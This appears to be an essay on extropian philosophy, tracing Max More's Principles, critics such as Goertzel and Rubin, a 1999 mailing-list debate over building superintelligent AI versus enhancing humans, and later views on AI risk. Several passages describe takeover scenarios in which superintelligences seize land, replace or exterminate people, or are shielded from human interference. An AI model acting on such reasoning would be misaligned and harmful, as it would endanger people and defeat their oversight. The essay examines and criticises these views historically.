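More tried to supply a reason in *From Human to Posthuman*. He argued that nature tends to seek new and more complex structures, that the drive to transform ourselves is part of our core, and that going beyond humanity is therefore natural. But in the same essay he mocked people who reject very long lives as unnatural, and he warned against "false reverence for Nature as we find it". He can't consistently reject naturalness as a reason to keep human beings as they are and then use it as a reason to change them. The essay's better argument is that people would gain health, time, intelligence and a choice about what they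 are like, all of which are benefits to persons.

### What More changed in 1998

When More revised the Principles, he strengthened both sides. The table compares passages from version 2.6, version 3.0 and the final version of 2003.

| Subject | 2.6 (1995 or January 1996) | 3.0 (1998) | 3.11 (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | "the merely human stage of evolution" | "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence" | "a transitional stage" between animals and posthumans |
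| Posthumans | "persons" who "embody extropy and generate more" | Neither phrase | Neither phrase |
| Technology | A means to "our most noble values" | The same, and not pursued "for its own sake" | The same, and a means of "improving life" |
| Facing the unknown | Extropians seek "to master reality" | They continue to "enjoy our lives ever more" | The same as 3.0 |
| Benevolence | Towards "all those who respect our rights" | Towards others and their "self-directed lives" | The same as 3.0 |
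| Staying the same | Not mentioned | "We decide for ourselves" | "Each individual should be free" to decide |

Several of the 1998 changes favour persons. More denied that extropians pursue technological advance for its own sake, and he replaced the mastery of reality with the enjoyment of life. He also widened his idea of benevolence. In version 2.6 it was close to a bargain in which extropians would be benevolent to people who respected their rights. In version 3.0 he connected it to "an appreciation of the value in other selves".

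The introduction changed in the other direction. In version 2.6, More wrote that transhumanism, like humanism, "values reason and humanity". Version 3.0 no longer listed humanity among the things valued, and it added the sentence about a transitory stage. But the same paragraph also gained a phrase about "values centered on our well being", so the evidence from this passage is mixed.

More's treatment of the old conclusion is just as hard to classify, because the passage about posthumans that he dropped contained both his most personal description of them and his most impersonal one. He wanted the new version to feel more sober, and the phrase "potentially immortal, unlimited individuals" didn't fit that tone, so the cut doesn't look like a considered decision between persons and progress.

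The 2003 version is more clearly about persons. Max More removed the sentence about a transitory stage, kept only the milder phrase shown in the table, and explained extropy as a metaphor for whatever contributes to our flourishing. But he also wrote that people should overcome constraints "as individuals, as organizations, and as a species". An organization can overcome its constraints while the people in it do badly, so he had not completely removed the idea of valuing progress itself.

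### A town that stops improving

Suppose the people of a town are healthy, clever and several hundred years old, and they like their lives and decide that they have improved enough. Nothing has gone wrong if all that matters is whether people are free and content, but the town is wasting its abilities if the growth of intelligence matters in itself.

More would disapprove of the town. In version 3.0 he called timidity and stagnation "unworthy of us". In *From Human to Posthuman* he wrote that someone who asks why we shouldn't accept our human limits sounds "timid, cringing, or self-satisfied". That is an insult, but he gives an argument later in the essay, where he claims that "meaningfulness and value require the continual making and breaking of forms". In his view, the contented townspeople lack something that a good life needs.

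This is still a claim about what is good for persons. Philosophers call this view perfectionist because it holds that a good life depends on developing one's abilities and not only on being content. A perfectionist and an admirer of progress would both criticize the town, but for different reasons, as a small change to the example shows.

Suppose the townspeople own a machine that becomes more intelligent every year and makes one discovery after another while they look after their gardens. Someone who valued only the growth of intelligence would have no complaint, since intelligence is growing again. Max More would still object, because the principle of Self-Transformation asks people to become better themselves, and a machine can't do this for them. His impatience with contented people therefore supports the person-centred reading, although at first it seems to count against it.

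More could still be wrong about the town. If the people there find their lives full of meaning, he would have to admit an exception or insist that they misunderstand their own lives. Either way, he would leave them alone. In version 3.0 he supported a system in which consenting people may try things that extropians consider "mistaken or foolish".

### The right to stay the same

In the second case, a man declines an upgrade that nearly everyone else has had. Self-Direction allows him to refuse, but More gave two kinds of reason for that freedom, and one supports it more strongly than the other in this man's case.

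Some of his reasons concern usefulness. He argued that a society that tries many things at once finds better solutions than one with a central plan, and that compulsion "breeds ignorance". While the upgrade is new, the man's refusal is useful because others can compare his life with theirs. But suppose that after a century everybody knows the upgrade is safe and works well. Nobody learns anything more from the man, and the food and energy he uses could run a much more capable mind. Someone who had tolerated him only for the sake of progress would now have a reason to stop.

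More's other reason is respect for people who have their own purposes, which still applies after an experiment ends. He relied on it less in version 2.6, where he mostly appealed to the usefulness of freedom and to mutual tolerance, asking extropians to allow other people the same liberty they wanted for themselves. In version 3.0 he added that self-direction applies to everyone and that extropians must therefore respect it in others. In 2003 he wrote that the choice of whether to change belongs to "each individual", where he had earlier written "we".

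More also let individuals decide what counts as an improvement. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he suggested that posthumans might have "more joy, less anger, or whatever changes each individual prefers". Someone who wanted to maximize intelligence would not leave that choice to each individual, since many people would choose more joy instead.

### Replacing people who object

Suppose that superior minds want the Earth's matter and energy, and that the people living there refuse to leave, to upload themselves or to die. Replacing them might make intelligence grow faster, but Version 3.0 would forbid it, because More wanted "trade not domination" and made no exception for minds that could use the planet better. Greg Burch, a list member, thought the principle too obvious to need a separate statement. In a 1996 message that More quoted, he wrote that the Principles strongly imply "a regime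 of liberty, reciprocity and maximal peace".

More's texts contradict the process-centred reading most directly here, but the protection they offer has two weaknesses when one side is much more intelligent than the other.

One is More's 2003 change, which limited the ban to the coercion of "mature, sound minds outside the realm of self-protection". He was presumably thinking of children, people with severe mental illness, and self-defence. But a superintelligence might see human adults roughly as adults see toddlers, and decide that the ban didn't cover them.

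The other is his statement that beings with "similar levels" of sapience, sentience and personhood have similar status. This could mean that every being above some threshold counts equally, or that status keeps rising with ability. If it rises in proportion, one mind with a million times a human's abilities counts for as much as a city of a million people, and its wishes could override their objections. More didn't choose between these. His ban on coercion fits a threshold much better, since he never allowed clever people to coerce less clever ones.

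### Short sight and short-sighted people

In the same essay More wrote that transhumanists do not regard human nature as "having any claim on our allegiance". Human nature is a set of traits, and one can reject some of them while caring about everyone who has them, as an optician can correct short sight out of concern for short-sighted people. The remark therefore need not express indifference to human beings, though it can sound that way out of context.

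More went on to write that we can reshape our nature in ways "we deem desirable and valuable", so people judge their own nature. He based moral concern on the qualities that make someone a person, such as the ability to reason and feel, rather than on membership of the human species. People therefore still count morally, whether or not anyone values their species.

Charles Rubin thought this openness was dangerous. He doubted that anyone could foresee what health and long life would mean after such changes, and in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* (2008) he argued that transhumanists hide their ignorance of the future behind a belief in diversity that is "perfectly consistent with human extinction". He saw something nihilistic in favoring many ways of not being human over being human.

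Rubin is right about consistency, because More would have no objection if everyone freely chose to become posthuman and the species ended. But nobody need die in that future, so "extinction" is misleading. A human way of life would disappear, and More could count that as a loss only if it were worse for somebody. Rubin thinks that way of life matters beyond its effect on individuals. His phrase "over being human" is less fair to the Principles, because More left everyone free to remain human.

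Max More saw a risk in going beyond humanism. He split the word "transhumanism" in two ways, using "trans-humanism" for its roots in the Enlightenment and "transhuman-ism" for its ambition to surpass human limits. He warned that some transhumanists might emphasize the ambition, neglect the roots, and then reject the principle of an open society.

### Air at fifty dollars a cubic metre

Ben Goertzel thought that many extropians had already abandoned humanism. In *The Extropian Creed*, he accused them of wanting to get rid of governments, moral restrictions "and eventually humanity itself", and of caring too little about poor people.

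His main evidence about humanity was a 1993 exchange between Hans Moravec and the writer Mark Dery. Dery asked how robots would affect society and the economy. Moravec replied that this was largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He added that unhappy lives and horrible deaths had always been part of life on Earth, and that in the long run only "what's left over" matters. He asked whether anyone now minds that the dinosaurs are extinct. Dery objected that he wouldn't compare failed reptiles with the people at the bottom of society, and Moravec answered that he would.

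Goertzel accepted that Moravec was playing devil's advocate and that More, with his benevolent Übermensch, had a different vision. He considered the contradiction between them the movement's "core weakness and a primary source of its energy". But he also wrote that extropianism included working towards the obsolescence of the human race, basing this on More's definition about the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form. Goertzel added the idea of obsolescence himself, whereas More wanted people to outgrow the human form. In 1999 More told the list, in explicit disagreement with Moravec, that he had no interest in being superseded by something better and wanted to become something better himself.

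The charge is true of Moravec's remarks but not of the Principles. It is partly fair to the movement, because Extropy Institute had Moravec give the keynote at its first conference, and More listed *Mind Children* among the ten books that newcomers should read first.

The charge of callousness to the poor has more support. Goertzel's example was his friend Sasha Chislenko, an extropian computer scientist who had grown up in the Soviet Union. Chislenko once told him, only half joking, that people should have to pay for air and that those who couldn't should suffocate. Goertzel later learned that this was a variation on a common libertarian argument, which More often repeated, that the air is polluted because nobody owns it. Chislenko had added the part about suffocation. In practice, according to Goertzel, Chislenko was unfailingly kind and generous.

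Goertzel had also once suggested to the mailing list that compassion might be an ethical universal. He remembered members responding with some insults and some rebuttals in the style of Ayn Rand, then returning to their previous topics. The list's archive shows more interest in the subject than he remembered. In August 1996 Burch wrote that nothing in extropian philosophy conflicted with compassion, and that he hoped his own capacity for it would grow along with his other abilities. In reply, More wrote that compassion and benevolence deserved "far more emphasis and discussion".

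A year later, in *Compassion vs. benevolence*, More (1997) wrote that he had little room for compassion in its literal sense of "suffering with" someone, which he thought became unhealthy if taken very far. He preferred benevolence, by which he meant civility, sensitivity and generosity. Another member, Lee Daniel Crocker, pointed out that compassion can also mean wanting others not to suffer, and More agreed the same day that benevolence included this. He was not indifferent to suffering, but his own remark about emphasis supports Goertzel's complaint that benevolence was "oddly understated".

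In versions 2.6, 3.0 and 3.11 of the Principles, More neither mentions poor people nor explains how they would get the technologies he describes. The World Transhumanist Association's definition of transhumanism does call for making technologies against ageing "widely available". More quotes that definition next to his own from 1990, which has no such phrase.

More's case for benevolence also weakens as people become less equal. In version 3.0 he described benevolence as a disposition to help others, not an obligation to sacrifice one's own interests. One of his reasons for it was that people tend to return kind treatment, and in 1997 he wrote that benevolence serves a person's true self-interest "in most circumstances". This is a good reason for neighbours to help each other, but a very poor person has little to give back, and any human might have almost nothing to offer a superintelligence.

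Goertzel imagined a distant future in which "cyborg despots" sell air at fifty dollars per cubic metre and quote old extropian writings to show that human deaths don't matter. An adult, who breathes about 11 cubic metres a day, would have to pay roughly $550 a day to stay alive. Killing people directly would break More's rule against coercion, but a strict libertarian might say that buying all the air and refusing to sell it cheaply coerces nobody. More would surely have condemned the despots, but he would have had to appeal to their benevolence, and he had never claimed that benevolence obliges anyone to give up a profit.

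## Did extropians want superhuman AI to replace people?

The despots in Goertzel's story were cyborgs, so they had presumably once been human. In July and August 1999, the extropians argued on their mailing list about minds that had never been human. Some wanted to build a superintelligent machine as soon as possible, while others wanted to make people smarter first. Hardly anyone in the argument wanted machines to kill people off. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was trying to build a superintelligent machine, wrote that it wasn't his job to care, and Hans Moravec had a reputation on the list for thinking that machines ought to inherit the future.

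### Who goes first?

The argument had come up earlier, in March 1999, when a subscriber who signed himself den Otter wrote that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could go through it himself. Michael Lorrey pointed out that somebody had to upload first, and proposed testing the candidates with lie detectors and making them swear an oath of office. Den Otter answered that the dangerous ones would fool the lie detector, and that even a kind person might turn murderous after uploading. He preferred to have a small group, bound by contract, all upload at the same moment.

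Den Otter came back to the subject on 22 July. He called Yudkowsky's plan to create a seed AI and hope that it would be benevolent "reckless to the point of being suicidal", and was surprised that such fierce individualists were so eager to put themselves at the mercy of a machine. Billy Brown, another subscriber, replied that uploading was much harder than its supporters realized. He recommended starting with links between brains and computers, so that people could move into software gradually. Den Otter agreed, and said that by uploading technology he had meant the whole range of brain enhancements. So he was defending intelligence amplification, with uploading at the end of it, and wanted to discourage conscious machines in the meantime.

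Paul Hughes (1999), in *IA vs. AI was*, sided with den Otter and gave the thread its new title. (He is not the James Hughes who wrote about transhumanist politics.) He thought he and den Otter were in a minority, and complained that most people on the list worshipped Moravec and Marvin Minsky as heroes, though he was giving his impression rather than a count. Minsky's behaviour at the third Extro conference had helped convince him that many AI researchers did not have "our best interest in mind".

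Less than an hour later, Yudkowsky asked Hughes to add him to the list of suspects, since he had openly declared that his first allegiance was not to humanity. He expected nanotechnology in 2015, superhuman AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040, with another 20 years before ordinary people could afford it. He thought that somebody would use nanotechnology to fight a war that might destroy all multicellular life, so anyone who waited for uploading would probably die before it arrived.

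Den Otter noticed that nanotechnology came five years before AI on this timetable, which was plenty of time to wipe out civilization. Choosing AI would shorten the dangerous period from 25 years to five without removing it. Yudkowsky hoped to close the gap by speeding up AI, but he thought his chance of success was falling to between 30 and 40 per cent.

The disagreement depends heavily on how likely such a war is in any one year. If the risk is p every year after 2015, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ.

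| Yearly risk of a war that kills everyone | Chance of lasting 5 years, until AI | Chance of lasting 25 years, until uploading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| 1% | 95% | 78% |
| 10% | 59% | 7% |

Yudkowsky's case for hurrying depends on a high yearly risk. If the risk is 10% a year, AI is the better bet even if it is only an eighth as likely as uploading to turn out well. At 1% a year, AI has to be at least 82% as likely as uploading to turn out well, and at 0.1% it has to be almost as likely.

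Den Otter thought the risk was lower, because the world had gone more than 50 years without a nuclear war. He also argued that people could fight nanotechnological weapons or escape into space, whereas a malevolent AI would kill everybody. Yudkowsky replied that a nuclear arsenal takes years and many resources to build and doesn't copy itself, while one person in a laboratory could have a full nanotechnological arsenal within hours. His main reason for hurrying was wrong, because 2015 passed without such weapons, though his argument would be a good reason for alarm if they were close.

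Yudkowsky also appealed to den Otter's self-interest. In late July he put den Otter's chance of being among the first six people to upload at 1%, which he called extremely optimistic, and the chance that AIs would be benevolent at 10%, which he called extremely pessimistic. He concluded that even a selfish person should prefer AI by ten to one. Den Otter asked why there should be only six places instead of 600 or 6,000, and whether anyone would step into a machine that killed its users nine times out of ten.

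The calculation also assumes that everybody outside the first six gets nothing. In March Yudkowsky had argued that a person whose self survived the change wouldn't kill other humans, in which case being seventh would be fine. By July he thought it much more likely that uploading and upgrading would destroy the original personality. That raises the problem of identity again, because den Otter might win the race and not survive as himself.

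Yudkowsky applied this distrust of upgraded humans to himself as well. He wrote in March that he wouldn't trust any mind unless he could see its source code, and that he would trust the AI he was designing more than himself.

### "Not my job"

Max More joined the thread on 28 July, when he had just begun to read it. He wasn't sure that anyone could change the relative pace of the two kinds of research, but he favoured augmenting human intelligence. He had no interest in something better taking his place, unlike Moravec and, if More had read him correctly, Yudkowsky. More wrote, "I want to *become* something better."

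On 1 August Yudkowsky confirmed that More had largely read him correctly. Yudkowsky didn't care whether AIs replaced people or uploaded them, because it was "not my job to care about that sort of thing", and he expected the first superintelligences to decide. If Moravec really believed that AIs should replace humanity, Yudkowsky considered him only "half a fanatic", because Moravec still presumed to know the answer.

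Yudkowsky didn't know what was ultimately right, and he was sure that nobody else did either. He reasoned that a superintelligence would have a better chance of finding out, so the most useful thing a person could do was to build one and protect it from interference. In his view, anyone who insisted that humanity must survive was guessing at an answer before the superintelligence had looked for it. He said he would move against people who advocated human extinction, and also against people who advocated human survival at all costs or tried to give an AI Asimov's Laws, the science-fiction rules that make robots protect and obey humans.

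He applied this to his own life. He wouldn't mind if AIs exterminated him because they no longer needed him for a goal he shared. He wouldn't live to see the goal achieved, but he had never pursued it for the sake of seeing it.

This position is consistent and unselfish, but it has two flaws. A machine might discover what is right and not want to do it. Ignorance is also a poor reason to be neutral about extinction. If nobody yet knows whether human lives matter, it is safer to keep people alive until somebody does, because a superintelligence that kills everyone and later discovers its mistake may be unable to correct it.

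Yudkowsky's view in 1999 was close to the process-centred reading of extropianism, but he wanted more intelligence because it might find out what was good, not because he thought it was good in itself. His practical advice was also more favourable to humanity than his principles were. He put the chance that superintelligences would be benevolent at 50%, though on some days he would have said 10% or 70%, and he believed that even at 10% AI was humanity's best chance of survival. But he added in brackets that it wasn't his job to care whether humanity survived.

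Den Otter wanted to feel "the glory of ascension" himself and had no interest in offspring, artificial or biological. He said that people who refused to join his uploading project because they feared a trick would "die like the lemmings they are". His example shows that someone can value persons over progress and still be alarming if he cares only about himself.

| | What he wanted first | His reason | His view of AIs replacing people |
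|---|---|---|---|
| Den Otter | Enhanced and uploaded humans, himself among them | He wanted to experience the future personally | A disaster worse than nuclear war |
| Yudkowsky | A superintelligent AI | War would come before uploading | For the AIs to decide |
| More | Enhanced humans | He wanted to become something better | He had no interest in it |
| Moravec, as den Otter described him | Intelligent robots | The future belongs to them | Right, and they would remember us as parents |

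### Would a superintelligence trade with us?

Den Otter claimed that a superintelligence would never help humans to upload, because it would be creating competitors. More was less afraid of superintelligences, and his reason was economic. He answered that by den Otter's reasoning adults should keep children ignorant. He said he would welcome a richer and better educated Africa because it would produce more ideas, goods and services for everyone. He argued that uploaded humans would likewise give a superintelligence more people to do business with.

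The principle of comparative advantage supports his view, though he didn't name it. Suppose a superintelligence is better than a human at everything, and each can spend an hour either drawing up designs or repairing equipment.

| | Designs in an hour | Repairs in an hour | Designs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The human spends an hour on one repair and trades it for five designs, when she could have made only one design herself in that time. The superintelligence gives up five designs instead of the ten it could have made in the time the repair would have taken it. This saves it only about 18 seconds, but both sides are better off.

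However, this proves only that both do better than they would without the trade, not that she can live on what she earns. The superintelligence will never give more than ten designs for a repair, because at ten it may as well do the work itself. If the food, land and energy she needs for each hour of work could instead run machines that make 50 designs, the owner of those resources will want at least 50 for them. She can offer at most ten, so she starves, even though every trade she made was good for both sides.

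Den Otter replied to More that a superintelligence that ran into an obstacle could simply build more computing modules. This makes her position worse, because if the superintelligence can build a repair machine that does each job at a cost of two designs, she can't charge more than two. He concluded that the value of other minds to a superintelligence would fall to zero and then become negative, because they would use up resources and might have hostile goals. On 1 August Yudkowsky wrote that two similar minds waste effort by duplicating each other's work, so cooperation between independent minds had no inherent economic advantage. Later that day he agreed that a superintelligence wouldn't need peers.

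She would be safer if she owned land, as long as the superintelligence respected her ownership. Suppose it wants her land and she asks a million designs for it. If it buys the land, it can keep trading with her, which saves it five designs an hour, or 400,000 over a working life of 80,000 hours. Buying therefore leaves it 600,000 designs worse off overall. It does better by seizing the land if that uses up the equivalent of fewer than 600,000 designs. As the superintelligence grows stronger, it needs fewer resources to seize the land, and as its repair machines improve, it loses less by ending the trade.

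More's examples have this weakness. Parents don't usually educate their children in order to trade with them. Europeans traded with Africans for centuries, but they also enslaved them and took their land when they had the power to.

Den Otter's argument has gaps too. He assigned peers a value of zero and then minus one without calculating either number. He also assumed that any rational being would want total control, which More said he wouldn't want even for himself. If several superintelligences existed, each would have some reason to support rules against seizure, since it might be the next victim. Such rules could also protect humans if the superintelligences chose to include them.

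More also had an argument that didn't depend on trade. He accepted that some uploads and superintelligences might well want to wipe people out, and agreed with den Otter that it made sense to face them "from a position of strength". This is a better argument for augmentation than the one about Africa, because people strong enough to deter robbery don't have to rely on being useful.

### A million contract lawyers

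In *If Uploads Come First*, an article for *Extropy*, Robin Hanson (1994) had already worked out what might happen to wages if uploading came before AI, as den Otter wanted. Hanson compared uploading to moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer can do this without understanding the program, as long as she understands the language it uses. Engineers might likewise copy a brain once they could model its smallest parts, long before they knew how to design a mind.

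Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has uploaded. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school, and it can borrow money to buy its own computer and body, then repay the loan from its fees. As long as lawyers earn more than her minimum, she has a reason to make more copies, and each one pushes fees down. In the end lawyers earn about as little as the most willing upload will accept, and a large share of them are copies of one woman. Many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs, although there are more lawyers than ever. Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early uploads would have poor bodies or none.

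He still thought that almost everyone could end up better off. With so much cheap labour the economy would grow, and the owners of companies and property would receive much of the gain. In an invented example, two people each earn $50,000 a year in wages, and one also gets $10,000 from investments. If wages fall by 90% and investment income rises tenfold, the worker with no investments has $5,000 a year and the other has $105,000. Hanson advised readers to buy mutual funds and, if they could find a way, to sell part of their future wages. He preferred taxing uploads to banning them, but admitted in a footnote that if every copy counted as a person, the tax would fall on the poor and benefit the relatively rich.

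In Hanson's future, as in the example of the woman with the repairs, ordinary people live on what they own, so he had to explain why uploads wouldn't take it from them. He compared this to asking why short people don't kill all the tall ones. His answer was that short people know blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. He recommended letting uploads live, work and trade among ordinary people, since violence is more common between groups that live apart.

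That is sensible advice, but ordinary people might find it hard to mix with the uploads he described. They would be about seven millimetres tall, have brains that run 260 times faster than ours, and glow in the air like Tinkerbell. A minute's wait for an ordinary person's answer would feel to them like more than four hours.

Hanson's article also counts against den Otter's hope that uploading would keep the future human. Competition would favour uploads who work hard for little, spend nothing on "frills", and regard the end of a copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken party. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people to upload might fill nearly all the world's jobs. Anyone who declined to be copied could expect "a rich but marginalized lineage". Hanson wasn't gloomy about this, since the uploads would have chosen many poorer copies over one rich one, much as parents choose children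 over leisure. But most people's values would disappear from most of the population, even if no machine ever attacked a human.

### Moravec's two futures

Moravec commented on a draft of Hanson's article, and he had already described a similar market. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992), which *Extropy* published in March 1993, he imagined a universe converted into computers, where programs and uploaded humans work to earn memory and computing time. Those that can't earn enough shrink and disappear, or merge with others.

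Moravec estimated that a human mind would fit into 10¹⁵ bits of memory. But human minds go mad without bodies, and a simulated body with somewhere to live would take about 1,000 times as much memory. An equally intelligent AI would need neither, so if memory has a price, the human would pay at least 1,000 times as much for the same amount of thinking. Moravec compared such a person to someone in a deep-sea diving suit plodding along among dolphins. He expected people to save money by giving up the simulated body, then to replace parts of their minds with better programs bought from AIs, until nothing about them was human. Whether anyone survives this depends on how gradually it happens and which values last.

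Moravec also wrote a much more comfortable version. In Moravec (1993), *The Age of Robots*, voters tax fully automated companies and pay everyone a pension, and the retirement age slowly falls towards birth. Engineers build the law into the machines that run the companies, so that the machines would rather be destroyed than break it. People who want to exceed broadly human limits must give up their legal rights and leave Earth with a generous severance payment. Unlike More, Moravec relied on votes and built-in obedience to protect ordinary people. He saw little wrong with keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", which fits badly with More's later view that machine intelligences with abilities similar to ours have a similar moral status.

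Moravec wrote in that essay that one could see the robots either as humanity's "worthy successor" or as humanity transformed. In a 1995 interview with Charles Platt of *Wired*, he said he preferred a mixture of the two views. When Platt suggested that the machines would bring about our demise, Moravec answered that he didn't consider it a demise. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us", as children are, and that people would choose them freely by buying one useful model after another.

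Subscribers to the list often discussed a cruder version of Moravec's views. Den Otter's description of him came from a television programme about robots. In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, another subscriber, recalled that in Moravec's later book *Robot* the first people to leave humanity behind would pick off everyone who followed them into space. Somebody asked where Moravec had written this, and Fehlinger couldn't check because he had lent out his copy. Anders Sandberg instead remembered the book describing a fast-changing market that might force latecomers into painful adaptations. He thought Moravec was a gradualist who didn't believe that the first posthuman would rule the rest. Extropians who wanted to show that they cared about people contrasted themselves with Moravec, and his remark about rocket stages made that easy. His plans for pensions got less attention in these exchanges.

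That same week, Hal Finney defended the idea of machine descendants. He thought it didn't much matter whether they were "meat or metal". People accept that they will die and their children will live on, so he asked why they should be horrified if machines lived on instead.

Finney's comparison is a fair answer to someone who objects to machines only because they are made of metal. It is a much weaker defence of replacing living people, because having children doesn't normally require the parents to die. It is also an odd argument to put to extropians, who had never accepted that they would die. Many had joined the movement hoping to avoid death.

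### What Yudkowsky remembered

By March 2000 Yudkowsky had begun to describe a future with more room for individuals. He proposed a "Sysop", a single superintelligence that would enforce rules to stop other powerful minds from violating anyone's rights. Den Otter asked where he had got his estimate of a 30% chance that this would work out for them, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had made it up. Den Otter suggested building between three and ten Sysops and having them vote, like the computers on the Space Shuttle. Yudkowsky still hadn't given up his old view. He wrote that if he and den Otter were superintelligent, and an objective third mind decided they needed killing, they would agree and commit suicide.

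In January 2001, Fehlinger told the list that Yudkowsky had often called humanity's ultimate fate unimportant, provided that the human race lasted long enough to create a superintelligence. Dale Johnstone objected that by "humanity" Yudkowsky must have meant human-ness, and that he certainly cared about people living now. Yudkowsky thanked Johnstone for phrasing it perfectly.

He then listed what had stayed the same since the day he first heard the word "Singularity". One of his main moral reasons for wanting it was to stop 150,000 people from dying every day. He saw no conflict of interest between humanity and the Singularity, and he thought people should get rid of any parts of human-ness that turned out to be a bad idea.

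He also listed how his views had changed. He now thought that individuals could opt out of the Singularity, which he had previously thought impossible, and that a superintelligence might need some extra effort to make it friendly, where before he had expected it to need none. He had also moved his date for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008.

The changes are real, but his account of what had stayed the same doesn't match the 1999 posts. At 150,000 deaths a day, a ten-year delay means almost 550 million deaths. Yet in July 1999 he asked den Otter whether it really mattered that much to either of them if an outcome took ten years or twenty. A few days later he estimated that humans had lived through five trillion years of experience. Another decade for six billion people would add about 1%, which he called "not really significant". He was partly making fun of den Otter, who wanted the extra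 decade for himself, but he was also seriously arguing that delay made a catastrophe more likely. Still, someone whose main concern was the daily death toll would hardly have put it that way.

Johnstone's explanation fails too. On 1 August 1999 Yudkowsky had written that he didn't care about "my own survival or the survival of humanity". His own survival meant staying alive, so the survival of humanity presumably meant the same, and not just the survival of human character traits. In the same post he wrote that he had once been certain that the Singularity was good and that its minds would be nice to us, but had since become unsure of everything except the need to find out what was right. So by his own earlier account, his views had not been constant since the first day.

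Yudkowsky's claim that there was no conflict of interest has more support. In March 1999 he had told den Otter that "we're all in this together", and in August he concluded that he was not at present opposed to the people who wanted humanity to survive. In December he said that the purpose of AI was to end human history before it got ugly, and that this was probably better than leaving things to human minds until they blew themselves up. He expected the Singularity to be people's best hope, but as Fehlinger correctly remembered, in 1999 he would have sided with the superintelligence if he had turned out to be wrong.

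In 1999, Yudkowsky thought it was wrong to build any particular concern for humans into an AI, because the AI should work out for itself what mattered. He had changed his mind by *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which treated benevolence as something engineers have to design. If an AI harms people because its makers left benevolence out, the makers are responsible, so it is their job to include it.

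Yudkowsky did not yet conclude that anyone should slow down. He later wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that even after he had noticed the problem of making an AI friendly, his younger self never said "Stop", because he hadn't understood "on a gut level" that he could really die. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) covered another debate about AI between him and More.

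## How do extropians judge the risk from AI now?

The people who argued about AI on the mailing list in 1999 still disagree, though Yudkowsky has changed sides. He once wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Max More's view has changed much less. He wants development to continue with some precautions, because he thinks stopping it would also cause deaths.

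### What caution costs

More's general rule for such decisions is the Proactionary Principle, his alternative to the precautionary principle. As he describes it, the precautionary principle has regulators block an innovation until somebody proves it safe. Under More's rule, anyone who wants to restrict an innovation must count the benefits people would miss as well as the harm they would avoid. His website, *Strategic Philosopher*, describes the rule as a way of balancing risk, progress and individual rights.

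Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year but has a 1% chance of killing 20,000 people before doctors notice the danger. Another year of trials would remove that risk. Releasing the drug now would lose 200 lives on average, while waiting would lose 1,000. A regulator who is blamed only for deaths from approved drugs will wait, but by More's principle patients should have the drug now. If the drug instead had a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive, releasing it would cause 82 million deaths on average, and by the same principle everyone should wait. So the principle can favour delay, and whether it does for AI depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is.

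The principle follows fairly naturally from Practical Optimism, since people can change strategy after a failure only if they are free to try things. In his 2023 essay "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", More complained that precautionary rules forbid trial and error and so reduce learning. But nobody can change strategy after a mistake that kills everyone, as the futurist David Wood pointed out in a reply. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) would let people make mistakes that cause local "harm", because they can learn from them, but wants a different approach for mistakes that could bring global "ruin".

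Max More replied in a comment that he had never opposed all precautions. His essay had proposed holding AI's creators and users accountable through liability law, product recalls, contracts and insurance, and he pointed out that these measures would slow AI down compared with doing nothing. He mainly wanted to avoid a central Department of AI. He gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a classic example of harmful regulation, and warned that companies often capture the agencies that regulate them.

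Liability works well for a car with faulty brakes but badly for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and the dead can't sue. A company worth $1 trillion that risks causing $100 trillion of damage can lose at most 1% of that amount.

### A surge, not a Singularity

Max More worries less than Yudkowsky, partly because he expects AI to change the world more slowly. He first argued this in 1998, when Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea of the Singularity.

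More questioned two steps in Vinge's reasoning. One was that human-level AI would lead quickly and almost automatically to superintelligence. More didn't doubt that human-level AI would arrive, but he argued that people already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists haven't used it to raise anyone to a higher level. Speed alone wouldn't help much either, since, as Vinge himself had written, a very fast dog still can't play chess. More thought that enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

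The other step in the argument was that a superintelligence would transform everything within weeks. Max More replied that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity," because a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organizations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved.

More gave no figures, but a standard formula shows how strong his brakes would have to be. Suppose that a share f of the time a project takes goes on things that faster thinking can't shorten, such as growing cells or waiting for permits. If thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

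S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times faster.

| Share of time that thinking can't shorten | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 5 times | 5 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

More's surge is therefore plausible in medicine or construction, where experiments and approvals take up much of the time, but much less so in mathematics or programming, where a project is nearly all thinking. A cleverer mind might also reduce f by learning more from each experiment.

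More has held this view ever since. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), a discussion with the inventor and forecaster, More treated a surge as one of three things people mean by "Singularity". *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012) quotes his objection that the curves in a Singularity become vertical, giving "an infinite rate of change in a finite amount of time". In 2025 he began a series of essays on the subject with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August. The brakes he means are economic, social, organizational and psychological.

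Ordinary exponential growth never becomes vertical. A quantity x does so only if its percentage growth rate rises as it gets bigger, for example if

dx/dt = kx², so that x = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

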